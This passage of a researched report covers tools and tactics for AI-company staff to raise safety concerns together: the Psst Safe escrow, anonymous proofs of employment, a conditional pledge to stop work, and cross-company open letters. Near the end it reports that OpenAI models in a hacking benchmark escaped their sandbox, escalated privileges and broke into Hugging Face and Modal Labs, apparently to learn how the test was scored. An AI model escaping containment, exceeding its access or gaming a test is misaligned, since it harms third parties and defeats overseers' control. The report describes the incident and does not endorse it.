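If they go ahead, Psst checks their account and helps them gather documents, though it doesn't accept large dumps of them. It may then help them write to a regulator, talk to members of Congress or work with a journalist, under their own names or anonymously. The first consultation is free. AIWI's *Psst*, an entry in its directory of support organisations, lists lawyers admitted in California, New York and Washington DC and a small defence fund. Psst also takes cases where nobody has broken the law, so it is more useful to AI staff than a service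 that handles only illegal conduct.

### How many witnesses a match needs

The chance of a match depends heavily on how many people know about the problem. In an invented example, each witness makes a deposit with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If there are *n* witnesses, the chance of at least two deposits is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.8ⁿ − *n* × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

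With ten witnesses, the chance of at least two deposits is 1 − 0.107 − 0.268, or about 62%. With three witnesses, it is 1 − 0.512 − 0.384, or about 10%. The table also shows the chance of at least three deposits, for an escrow that requires three.

| Witnesses | At least two deposits | At least three deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 26% | 6% |
| 10 | 62% | 32% |
| 20 | 93% | 79% |

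Someone who has already made a deposit has better odds of a match, because only one other witness needs to deposit a report too. Her chance is 87% if she is one of ten witnesses and 36% if she is one of three.

A company can therefore make matches much rarer by restricting information to small teams, even if it doesn't know about escrows and punishes nobody. For three witnesses to have the same 62% chance of a match as ten, each would need a probability of about 0.58 of making a deposit, instead of 0.2. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that technology companies were increasingly separating information in this way, which made it harder for one person to see the full extent of a problem. Some of this is ordinary security, since AI developers have good reason to protect their models from theft.

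Real witnesses are not independent either. If the whole team fears the same manager, they may all stay silent, and if some of them hear that a colleague has used the Safe, they may use it too.

Psst can partly compensate by matching broadly. Its labels cover a company and an area of work rather than a particular incident, so the tester could match with an engineer on another team who had seen the new model give dangerous answers. Without the match, they might never have realised they were looking at the same problem. But broad labels also produce poor matches. Ayres and Unkovic worried about pairing a serious complaint with a trivial one, which would leave the person with the serious complaint almost as exposed as if she had spoken alone. The tester would gain very little from being matched with someone complaining about the wording of a safety report.

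### Proving employment without giving a name

An escrow also needs some assurance that its depositors work where they claim to. In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on tools for this and prototyped three methods. None of them needs the employer's cooperation, which a blind signature scheme requires. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, has explained how each one works.

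**Network address.** Large organisations own known blocks of internet addresses, so a connection from one of them suggests the user is inside the company. A direct visit to a whistleblowing site would alert the company, so this method hides the destination. The employee's browser opens an encrypted connection to an innocuous website on a large hosting network. The network reads a line inside the encrypted traffic and forwards the message to Psst's verification server. The server checks the address and returns a signed token stating that an anonymous user was recently on the company's network. The employee can attach the token to a deposit later, from home.

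Smaller companies often have no such block of addresses, and visitors can use a company's network too. The method also requires the employee to connect from work, which Psst otherwise tells people never to do. The disguise would work against someone watching the network, but not against monitoring software on a company laptop.

LinkedIn and GitHub let users verify their profiles by confirming a work email address. The lab built a browser extension that records what LinkedIn's server sends to the employee's browser and produces a cryptographic proof that the profile has a confirmed address at the company. The proof leaves out the employee's name and the rest of the address. The method also works for former employees who confirmed the address before they left.

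Many mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to every outgoing message to show which organisation sent it. The lab's tool uses this signature to check where an employee works. It generates a random grocery list, which she emails from her work account to her personal one. She then downloads the message and uploads it to the tool, which checks the signature and the list and gives her a credential. The list prevents someone who has only received an email from the company from passing it off as their own.

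To the company, the email looks like a shopping list that an employee has sent to herself. But an email normally shows its sender's address, so she has to trust whoever runs the checking server. The company's mail system will probably also keep a copy, so if the server's records leaked, the company could search its archive for the matching list.

All three methods show that a person is or was connected to a company, but not that she knows anything about the concern she reports. They also may not stop one employee from creating her own match by making two deposits. Trapp expects lawyers and journalists to weed out spurious reports once they read them.

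### Escrows without a single trusted operator

Psst's lawyers can read a deposit before there is a match, and Gibson would like to change that. "The idea is to remove me from the process," she told TIME when the Safe opened. She was then considering a secure language model that would compare deposits automatically. Harvard's lab has since built a prototype of a different solution, the Rendezvous Protocol, which uses cryptography and several independent servers.

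The protocol uses secret sharing. To split a secret number among five servers so that any three can recover it, the software draws a random curve of a type that three points determine, with the secret as its starting height. Each server gets one point on the curve. Any three servers can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and read off the secret. Two points reveal nothing about the secret, because curves with every possible starting height pass through them.

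Under the protocol, the tester's device first encrypts her report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst, can read it. It then splits the encrypted report among the servers, along with her proof of employment and a label such as "AI safety". Once enough deposits about the same company carry the same label, each server sends its fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports. Even if all the server operators colluded, they could not read the report, because they would have only encrypted text. Psst could read a report early only if it got fragments from enough servers to reassemble it. As an extra safeguard, the lab suggests running the matching inside sealed areas of processors that even a server's owner cannot inspect.

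Arun and colleagues had gone further with their Secure Allegation Escrow, in which the person's identity is also secret until there are enough matches. Several organisations with different interests, ideally in different countries, run it together:

1. An employee proves her identity to a certifying body and registers with all the organisations. Her software creates a fixed number of one-time keys. The organisations jointly approve these keys, but each sees only a fragment of each key.
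2. When she has something to report, she connects through Tor, a network that hides her internet address, and presents one of her keys. The organisations can verify that it belongs to a registered person. They can't tell who she is, because none of them has seen the whole key before.
3. She submits her report in encrypted form and chooses how many matching reports there must be before anyone may read it.
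4. The organisations work together to turn the name of the accused into a code, without any of them seeing the name. Reports with the same code match.
5. When there are enough matching reports, a majority of the organisations combine their fragments. They recover the reports and the identities of the people who made them, and pass both to an authority named in advance.

If fewer than half the organisations are dishonest or hacked, those organisations cannot identify anyone or read a report early. The system therefore requires trust in a majority of the organisations rather than in any one of them. To keep the system fast, the designers accepted that the organisations can sometimes see that two sealed reports match before either is due for release.

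Timing could still expose someone. If an engineer registered the day after an argument about a test, a dishonest organisation could guess why. Arun and colleagues recommend that people register well before they have anything to report, perhaps when they join a company. The organisations would also file fake reports at random times to hide the real ones.

The system releases a group of reports only when the group is large enough to meet the personal threshold of everyone in it. Suppose three people ask for at least two, three and five matching reports, counting their own. The system releases nothing. If a fourth person then asks for three, it releases every report except that of the person who asked for five. Ayres and Unkovic had considered this design but expected it to produce fewer investigations, because cautious people would choose high thresholds that would never be met. Arun and colleagues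 replied that one or two allies may not be much protection against an employer, and suggested that a threshold of 50 might sometimes be more suitable.

If a fifth of witnesses make a deposit, 50 reports require about 250 witnesses. A skipped test would have too few witnesses, but a company-wide practice could have enough. OpenAI's exit agreements might have produced 50 reports, since hundreds of people may have signed one. The secrecy terms prevented signers from discussing the agreements with each other.

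Arun and colleagues proved their design secure under stated assumptions and built a working prototype, but there is no sign that AI staff can use it. Psst describes only the simpler matching by company and area of work, which it calls Version 1.0.

### Weaknesses

Waiting for a match is a poor choice when the danger is urgent. If the tester made her deposit on 1 June and the company planned to release the model on 20 June, a colleague might not report the same concern until August. Psst doesn't require anyone to wait. It aims to arrange a meeting with a lawyer within five days for anyone who asks, and offers a phone contact for more urgent cases. This helps someone who knows that her concern is urgent, but not someone who would have told her manager straight away if the Safe had not offered a less frightening option. Ayres and Unkovic wanted depositors to be able to turn a waiting report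 into a direct complaint at any time, and Psst also lets people change their minds.

Companies could also plant false deposits. A security manager who suspected a leak might deposit an invented concern about the skipped test and see whether a lawyer called to report a match. Psst would not tell him who else had made a deposit, but he would learn that somebody had. If only three people knew about the test, that might be enough to identify the depositor. Checking that depositors work at the company would not stop him, because he is an employee.

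Arun and colleagues tried to deter such probes by linking every report to a real identity, so that the authority would learn the prober's identity along with the others. They also ensured that a probe could detect only reports that would be released at the same time as the probe. Ayres and Unkovic suggested that depositors should be unable to withdraw a report for a year or two. Psst offers anonymity and lets people back out at any time. Honest depositors value this, but it also makes probing less risky. Psst's best defence is probably to have a lawyer question each depositor before revealing a match, much as Callisto's counsellors review matches first. Psst has not explained how it would recognise a planted deposit.

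A court order is a more direct threat, since an opponent could sue Psst for the decryption key, as TIME pointed out. Psst promises not to hand over deposits willingly and to fight any attempt to force it to. It also relies on legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, so anyone who asks to speak to a lawyer, immediately or after a match, confirms that she is seeking legal advice. Privilege is strong protection in an ordinary lawsuit, but it has exceptions and cannot stop a hacker or a government that ignores the law. An employee who deposits anonymously has less to fear from a court order because Psst does not know her name. Splitting deposits among servers in several countries would also help until there is a match, but afterwards the recipient has the full reports.

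Even a perfectly secure escrow cannot hide a source if very few people knew the information. Gibson's argument that a company cannot easily work out which member of a group provided which information, and so cannot single anyone out, is convincing for a large group, but in a team of three, a match makes each person more suspect. If the company knows that one member has spoken, a random guess is right a third of the time, but if it learns that two have, a guess is right two-thirds of the time. The two would not be alone, their reports would corroborate each other, and their employer might hesitate to dismiss most of a team, but each would be easier to identify than a single source. Psst's lawyers could reduce this risk by leaving out details or not disclosing how many sources there are.

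Finally, depositors depend on Psst to stay honest, secure and in operation. The Safe runs in a web browser, so users must trust the server that delivers its software each time they visit. TIME judged it marginally more vulnerable than a messaging app such as Signal, which Psst recommends for later conversations. Jones reported that Psst had five employees in August 2025 and depended on a private technology foundation and individual donors. A deposit might need to wait years for a matching report, and a charity can run out of money before then. Callisto once announced that it would probably have to close because of unexpected funding problems. Spreading an escrow among several organisations makes it harder for any one of them to betray a depositor, but all of them need funding.

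### Use so far

The only published figures come from *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits in the Safe from 55 employees. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, and the great majority wanted to remain anonymous. The matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled those of a colleague, but Gibson could not give details.

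If most of the 55 also asked for a lawyer straight away, fewer than 28 were waiting for a match. They could have come from anywhere in the technology industry or the US government, so two deposits were unlikely to be about the same problem at the same company. Gibson acknowledged that Psst needed to make the matching feature better known.

One of the depositors was Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, who later sued Meta, alleging that it ignored serious security flaws. Psst advised him and helped him find an employment lawyer at no cost to him. Psst's other well-known case involved former Microsoft employees who revealed that the company was selling AI to oil producers while promoting it as a way to cut emissions. They had come forward as a group before the Safe opened. Both cases suggest that Psst gives insiders useful legal and media support, but neither is known to have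 involved a match.

Gibson hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year, and for more people to use the matching feature. Psst does not appear to have published figures for that year, or disclosed how many deposits came from AI developers, how long depositors usually wait, or whether anyone has faced retaliation after using the Safe.

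## A pledge to stop work that binds only if enough researchers sign

A conditional pledge binds the person who makes it only if a stated number of others make it too, just as crowdfunding backers pay only if a project reaches its goal. In May 2026 a contributor to the LessWrong forum proposed one for AI researchers in a post called *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* Signers would pause work on making AI more capable for some months if enough researchers at every leading developer had also signed.

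### The proposal

The author suspects that many researchers continue work that worries them because quitting alone would change little. The public may then conclude that the risks are small, since the people who know the technology best are still building it. The author modeled the pledge on an agreement among synthetic biologists to halt their work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

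The first step would be a survey. Earlier surveys measured AI researchers' concerns, and in one from 2023 about 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled biological weapons. In the new one, staff at the leading developers would say whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stops them. Respondents could lose their jobs over their answers, so the author thinks the survey needs approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

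If the survey found enough support, a website would collect pledges. Each signer would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each developer signed. The author left both numbers open and suggested seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If N were 50, the pledge would bind only if at least 50 employees at each company signed, or at least 350 in total.

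K determines how much the pledge costs each signer. Ganz and Koch cite median pay of $557,000 for Anthropic engineers. At that pay, three months without salary or vesting would cost a signer about $139,000, and a year would cost the full $557,000.

"Walking away" could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave. It could also mean walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. The risks are very different. A manager who has approved a sabbatical can hardly punish someone for taking it, but managers would be unlikely to approve fifty sabbaticals at once. Researchers who refuse all but safety work stay at work, where they can still notice problems, but this option requires a distinction between safety and capability research that the author does not make.

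The author expects some researchers to refuse to sign because they think that their own work is harmless, that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or that a stoppage would achieve nothing. Others could not afford months without pay, or would fear for their careers and reputations. Staff on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny and consequences well beyond dismissal.

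### Why a threshold can help

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled people who join an action only once enough others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he also suggested strikes, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. AI researchers who depend on a visa or hold a lot of unvested equity probably have higher thresholds too.

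In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would be willing to be second. A small change in one person's threshold therefore reduces the number who act from 100 to one.

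A pledge can get the altered crowd past this gap. Suppose it takes effect only at 100 signatures. Anyone who signs will either act with 99 others or not have to act. Nobody's threshold is above 99, so all 100 can sign and act. If the pledge takes effect at 50 signatures, a signer can be sure of acting with only 49 others. Exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or less, so those 50 sign and act. If they act openly, the person with a threshold of 50 then has enough company to join, and the rest follow one at a time.

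| Signatures required | People willing to sign | What happens in the altered crowd |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | – | One person acts |
| 2 | 1 | The pledge fails and one person acts |
| 3 | 3 | Three act, and the rest can follow |
| 50 | 50 | Fifty act, and the rest can follow |
| 100 | 100 | All 100 act together |

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join without a pledge. For every number of people already acting, short of the whole group, a larger number must have thresholds at or below it. If this fails at any number, not everyone will join. A pledge that requires *m* signatures has to meet the condition at only one point: at least *m* people must have thresholds of *m* − 1 or less. In their most extreme example, everyone has a threshold of one, so they all want to act but each waits for somebody else to start.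 A pledge that required two signatures would be enough to get them to act.

Three signatures would be enough in the altered crowd, but the first three signers would be badly exposed if the others hesitated. Requiring more signatures protects signers better against early retaliation.

Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter did not test his model on real events. They also found in simulations that a little randomness in people's decisions can restart a stalled crowd, because eventually somebody acts before their threshold is met. Something like this may have happened in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", and some staff at the leading companies then urged their executives to pause. But many of them had been alarmed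 since July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so his resignation was not the only cause.

Granovetter's team also simulated the altered crowd with people paying more attention to their friends than to strangers, and participation rarely rose above five to ten people. Private conversations between worried colleagues may therefore achieve much less than a pledge.

### How high to set the number

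Real thresholds are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Granovetter also tried a bell curve, with an average threshold of 25 among 100 people. About six people joined when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly everyone joined when it was just over. No organiser could tell those crowds apart in advance, but with a pledge the difference would not matter. With a standard deviation of 12, about 98 of the 100 people have thresholds of 49 or less, so a pledge requiring 50 signatures would have nearly twice as many willing signers as it needed.

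The drawback of having more willing signers than the pledge needs is that free-riding returns. If the pledge needs fifty signers and exactly fifty people are willing, each knows that it will fail without her, but if 98 are willing, she can leave it to the others.

The survey could help set N by asking people how many colleagues would have to sign with them. Organisers could instead let each signer name her own number. The operator would then look for the largest group in which everyone's condition was met, much as the escrow designed by Arun and colleagues does with reports. In the altered crowd, that group is all 100 people. If the person with threshold 50 refused to take part, a pledge fixed at 100 would fail, but the operator of a flexible pledge would still find a group of 50. As with escrows, cautious people might name numbers that the pledge would never reach.

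### Running the pledge

The author imagines a secure website that keeps names confidential until the threshold is met and then publishes them, but does not say who would run it. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, another LessWrong post, discusses a related promise to resign if a company crosses agreed red lines, and suggests that a third party could hold the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed. As with an escrow, splitting each identity among several organisations would be safer than trusting one. This would suit a pledge because nobody needs the names before the threshold is met.

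Until then, the website would show a running total for each developer under a code letter, such as 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B". Signers could make plans as the threshold approached, and the public could see how many researchers would make a real sacrifice to slow AI down. But employers could watch the total too, and might offer bonuses or issue warnings as it rose. The code letters would not hide much, since OpenAI could probably guess which was its own if one total jumped the day after a tense meeting there. Rounding the totals and updating them once a month would reveal less.

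Signers would have to use their real names and prove where they work. The author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address with zero risk and has no full solution. Proof of employment would not be enough, because fifty signatures from a company's lawyers and sales staff would meet the threshold N without slowing research. The operator would also need to check what signers do.

Sham signatures are harder to stop. Suppose N is 50 and 40 researchers at one company have signed sincerely. If ten managers loyal to the company then sign, it reaches its number. If the other developers also reach theirs, the website publishes the names, and the 40 discover that they are ten sincere signers short of N. The rule that every developer must reach N limits the damage, since a company can inflate only its own total. Managers who signed and then kept working would also have broken a public promise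 made under their own names.

The author would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and thinks they should if they leave the company. Free withdrawal makes it easier to sign, but the totals may include people who intend to drop out at the last moment. To address this, the operator could privately ask every signer to confirm within a week once the totals passed N, and publish the names only if enough of them did.

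The proposal has no deadline, so somebody who signed in June 2026 might have to stop work two years later, even if they had since changed jobs and taken on a mortgage. It would be fairer if the pledge expired on a set date and the operator then destroyed the list.

The author thinks even a pledge that never takes effect would have some value, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments should not rely on the industry to regulate itself. Companies could just as easily cite the failure as proof that their staff are not very worried. Both readings could be wrong. In Granovetter's altered crowd, 99 people do nothing, although nearly all of them would join if a few more went first.

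### Whether signers would keep their word

A pledge protects each signer only if the others honour it. Suppose the fifty signers in the altered crowd all stop work except the person with threshold 10, who changes her mind. The other 49 now have 48 companions each, so the person who needed 49 goes back to work. That leaves the person who needed 48 with only 47, and she goes back too. This continues until only ten people are still off work. The bell-curve crowd could withstand many more defections. If twenty of its 98 signers stayed at work, the remaining 78 would still have more companions than any of them needed.

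A court is very unlikely to force researchers to stop work because they signed a pledge on a website. Publishing their names would put some pressure on them to keep it, but outsiders could not tell whether a signer who kept her job had switched to safety research.

The evidence on whether people and companies in AI keep promises that require sacrifice is anecdotal and mostly discouraging. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes asking many senior people, over several months, to act on their stated concerns about AI. Nearly all declined, and one well-known researcher agreed on stage to seek a statement from his organisation, but none appeared. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, argues that AI companies usually abandon their promises once these become expensive. He notes that in 2025 Google dropped a policy against AI applications likely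 to cause harm. However, none of these people had been assured that others would act with them, which is the assurance a conditional pledge is meant to provide.

Equity may be the largest obstacle. A commenter on the resignation proposal found it hard to imagine many employees giving up unvested stock, and someone replied that people who resign also lose all their bargaining power. Signers of the conditional pledge give up less, because they keep their jobs and equity unless the company dismisses them. Another commenter suggested strike funds and negotiated protection for vesting. Non-profits, which are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, could also help people who lost their visas, but they would have to offer real jobs to many expensive researchers at once.

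### What a leaked list would cost

If the list leaked at 20 signatures, those 20 people would be exposed before the threshold protected them. Take again the invented engineer with $2 million of unvested equity, who would accept an expected loss of $200,000. Her expected loss was $600,000 if she spoke alone and $60,000 if she spoke with fifty colleagues. Assume that an early leak would be as bad for her as speaking alone, and that the pledge otherwise reaches its threshold. If *p* is the chance of a leak, she reaches her limit when:

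*p* × $600,000 + (1 − *p*) × $60,000 = $200,000

This gives a *p* of about 26%, so she could sign even if she trusted the website only moderately. But the $60,000 was based on a 3% chance of dismissal for raising a concern in a group, and a company would probably react more harshly to people who stopped work for months. If the chance of dismissal were 10%, the stoppage itself would cost her an expected $200,000, and she could not accept any risk of a leak.

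The earliest signers would run the greatest risk, because an employer could more easily punish five people on a leaked list than 45. The pledge therefore reduces the first-mover problem but does not remove it. Staff already worry about being named. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nearly a quarter of the early signatories were anonymous, although the letter did not ask them to give anything up.

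### A veto for every developer's staff

Requiring N signatures from every developer assures signers that no rival will pull ahead while they stop work, but it also lets the staff of any one company block the pledge by not signing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed the statement, which opposed building superintelligence under present conditions. No current staff at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba had signed. If a pledge to stop work had drawn the same signers, the lack of signatures at those four companies would have blocked it even with N set at one.

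The July letter attracted many more signatories but was just as uneven across companies. The copy of the list saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from everywhere else. If one in ten had also pledged to stop work, there would be about 53 pledges at Anthropic, 33 at OpenAI, 19 at Google and 6 at Meta. With N at 50, only Anthropic would reach the threshold. N would have to fall to six for Meta to reach it, and losing six researchers would hardly slow Meta down.

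The author asks whether a version without the Chinese developers could work. The pledge could also require any four of the seven developers. Either change would prevent the people least able to sign from blocking the pledge, but would leave some developers free to continue. A commenter on the proposal tried to estimate how much this would matter, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 160, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154, and the leading score was rising by about 13.6 points a year. The commenter estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. The author agreed that the second tier was close behind, and pointed out that Meta and xAI were on the list.

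On those figures, staff at the leading companies could stop work for two months without much risk of being overtaken, and they might not need everyone else to join them. A short K therefore reduces both what signers give up and the need for the veto.

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November 2026 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests a smaller arrangement between staff at two companies. If OpenAI's managers wanted to adopt a model design that was harder to monitor, and argued that Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company tried. If they agreed, both groups could refuse to build it. This arrangement needs only two groups of staff and one clear demand, whereas signers of the May pledge would ask their employers for nothing and return after K months. The post concedes that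 the plan might be close to the limits of the law, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design. The Irish Times reported that companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

### Whether anyone would miss the strikers

A stoppage slows AI development only if the companies cannot easily do without the people who stop. Colleagues who had not signed could take over the most urgent work, and a training run already under way might need few of the strikers. The commenter who raised the two-to-five-month gap also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. In that case, signers should promise to spend the time on safety research rather than just not work.

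The author replied that the general consensus was that the companies still needed their researchers and a walkout would slow them down, but accepted that this might not be true for much longer. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* goes further, arguing that top AI researchers are so scarce that a company would negotiate if a dozen threatened to leave, even though US employers may hire permanent replacements for many kinds of striker. That may be true of a dozen top researchers, but probably not of fifty people chosen only because they were willing to sign.

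Experience at Google gives reason for caution about such a pledge. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the US military's use of Gemini on classified networks, but Google allowed it anyway. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that petitions and threats of resignation no longer influenced the company as they had eight years earlier. However, the employees who signed the letter had not stopped work, so its failure is weaker evidence about strikes than about petitions.

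AI systems may eventually replace the researchers who strike. The Astral Codex Ten post warned that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027. Writing in May 2026, Lovely doubted predictions that companies would fully automate AI research that year, but expected researchers to lose their leverage once companies did. This is a reason to organise a pledge soon and to set a deadline for reaching its threshold, since a pledge that took effect in 2029 might bind people whose absence no longer mattered.

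### Whether anyone has tried it

The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had run the survey or opened the pledge.

The Irish Times reported that staff had also started to organise through office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and through a new group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, whose founders wanted stronger safeguards. By November, according to *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, the coalition was supporting employees who wanted to organise and looking into other ways to do so.

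## Open letters signed by staff of several AI companies

Nobody seems to have opened the conditional pledge for signatures, but staff at AI developers have publicly made several joint demands. The most forceful came from OpenAI alone, where about 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened in November 2023 to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed three days earlier. They also told the directors to step down. Within two days OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a largely new board.

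OpenAI could hardly have operated after losing 91% of its staff. The threat to leave was also unusually safe to make, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left. If OpenAI had collapsed, employees would probably have lost a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The first-mover problem had almost reversed, because nine in ten employees had signed and refusing drew more attention than signing.

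The signers wanted their chief executive back, and the directors they helped to remove had been responsible for holding OpenAI to its safety mission. Meeting a safety demand normally means giving up time or money, which can reduce the value of the signers' own equity, so such a demand is unlikely to attract close to 91% of staff. Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board too, so nobody can say how much the letter achieved by itself.

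### The Pentagon dispute and "We Will Not Be Divided"

Thirteen staff of two companies signed the Right to Warn letter. A far larger group formed in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models to surveil American citizens or run fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

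Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that they also claimed the Pentagon had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That law lets the government direct private companies to meet defence needs.

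The signers were trying to defeat a bargaining tactic. If Google's managers think that OpenAI is about to accept the Pentagon's terms, they may accept first to avoid losing the contract, and OpenAI's managers may reason the same way about Google. The signers wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). A joint public list shows both companies where hundreds of employees stand, and each knows that the other has seen it. This can be enough to defeat the tactic if each company would prefer to refuse as long as its rival does, but it does much less if either company wants the contract regardless.

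The open letter initially had nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*. By 28 February it had 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google. The highest published count is "nearly a thousand", in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits. Dean was a sensible person to approach because he had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. But a private letter cannot reassure OpenAI's staff that Google's staff will hold firm unless it becomes public, as this one did when the New York Times reported it.

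### How an anonymous signature works

The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" confirmed that signers were current employees, but let them keep their names off the public list. Suppose an engineer at Google wants to sign a letter of this kind without publishing her name. The usual process has four steps:

1. She proves that she works at Google. She might click a link sent to her work email address, fill in a form while logged in to her work account, or send a photograph of her staff badge.
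2. She chooses how her entry will look to the public, for example "Anonymous, Google".
3. An organiser checks the proof, makes sure that she has not signed twice and approves the entry.
4. The organisers delete the proof and her name, and only the public entry remains.

When a Google employee signs an open letter without publishing her name, her signature is anonymous to readers and, unless her name leaks, to Google. The organisers know who she is and can only keep her name confidential, so she should ask how many of them can see it, where they store it and when they will delete it.

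The first step can leave records that deletion cannot remove. A link sent to a work address leaves a record on Google's mail server, and a form completed through a work account may leave one too. Photographing a badge with a personal phone avoids both records, but a badge is easier to fake than a working email account.

Organisers also need to recognise duplicates after they have deleted the names. They could use a secret key to compute a hash of each email address, a code that software cannot easily turn back into the address. Without the key, if the hashes leaked, Google could identify signatories by hashing every address on its staff list and looking for matches. The key prevents this only if the organisers keep it safe and destroy it when the letter closes.

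Deleting the records used to verify signatures protects signers but makes the letter harder to defend. If a company later claims that half the anonymous signatures are fake, the organisers will have no records left to disprove it. An independent auditor could check a random sample of the signatures before the organisers delete the records.

### The Hugging Face breach and "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked other companies. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how the models used an unknown flaw in network software, gave themselves extra privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They then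 inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions.

Nolan reported that the models used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the models also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Early reports described an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers, but METR later investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

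A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

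The signers asked for the means to slow AI development if it becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that they had urged the government to slow development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

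Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does. If that is right, learning that a rival's staff are also worried is not enough to make a company stop, because the rival would still gain by continuing. This is a harder problem than the one "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to solve, and it explains why the signers turned to a government. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to limit the computing power their AI systems could use for AI research, each would want proof that the other was complying and a penalty if it wasn't, and neither could supply these alone.

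### Who signed it

The list that akrolsmir saved on launch day had 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August, and Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, reported 1,386 on 10 November. The launch-day count was therefore about 82% of the November total.

The organisers had probably collected most of those signatures before they published anything. This simple method reduces the first-mover problem, because the public and the employers see more than a thousand names at once and cannot tell who signed first. The risk, as with a conditional pledge, is that the names leak before publication.

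Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
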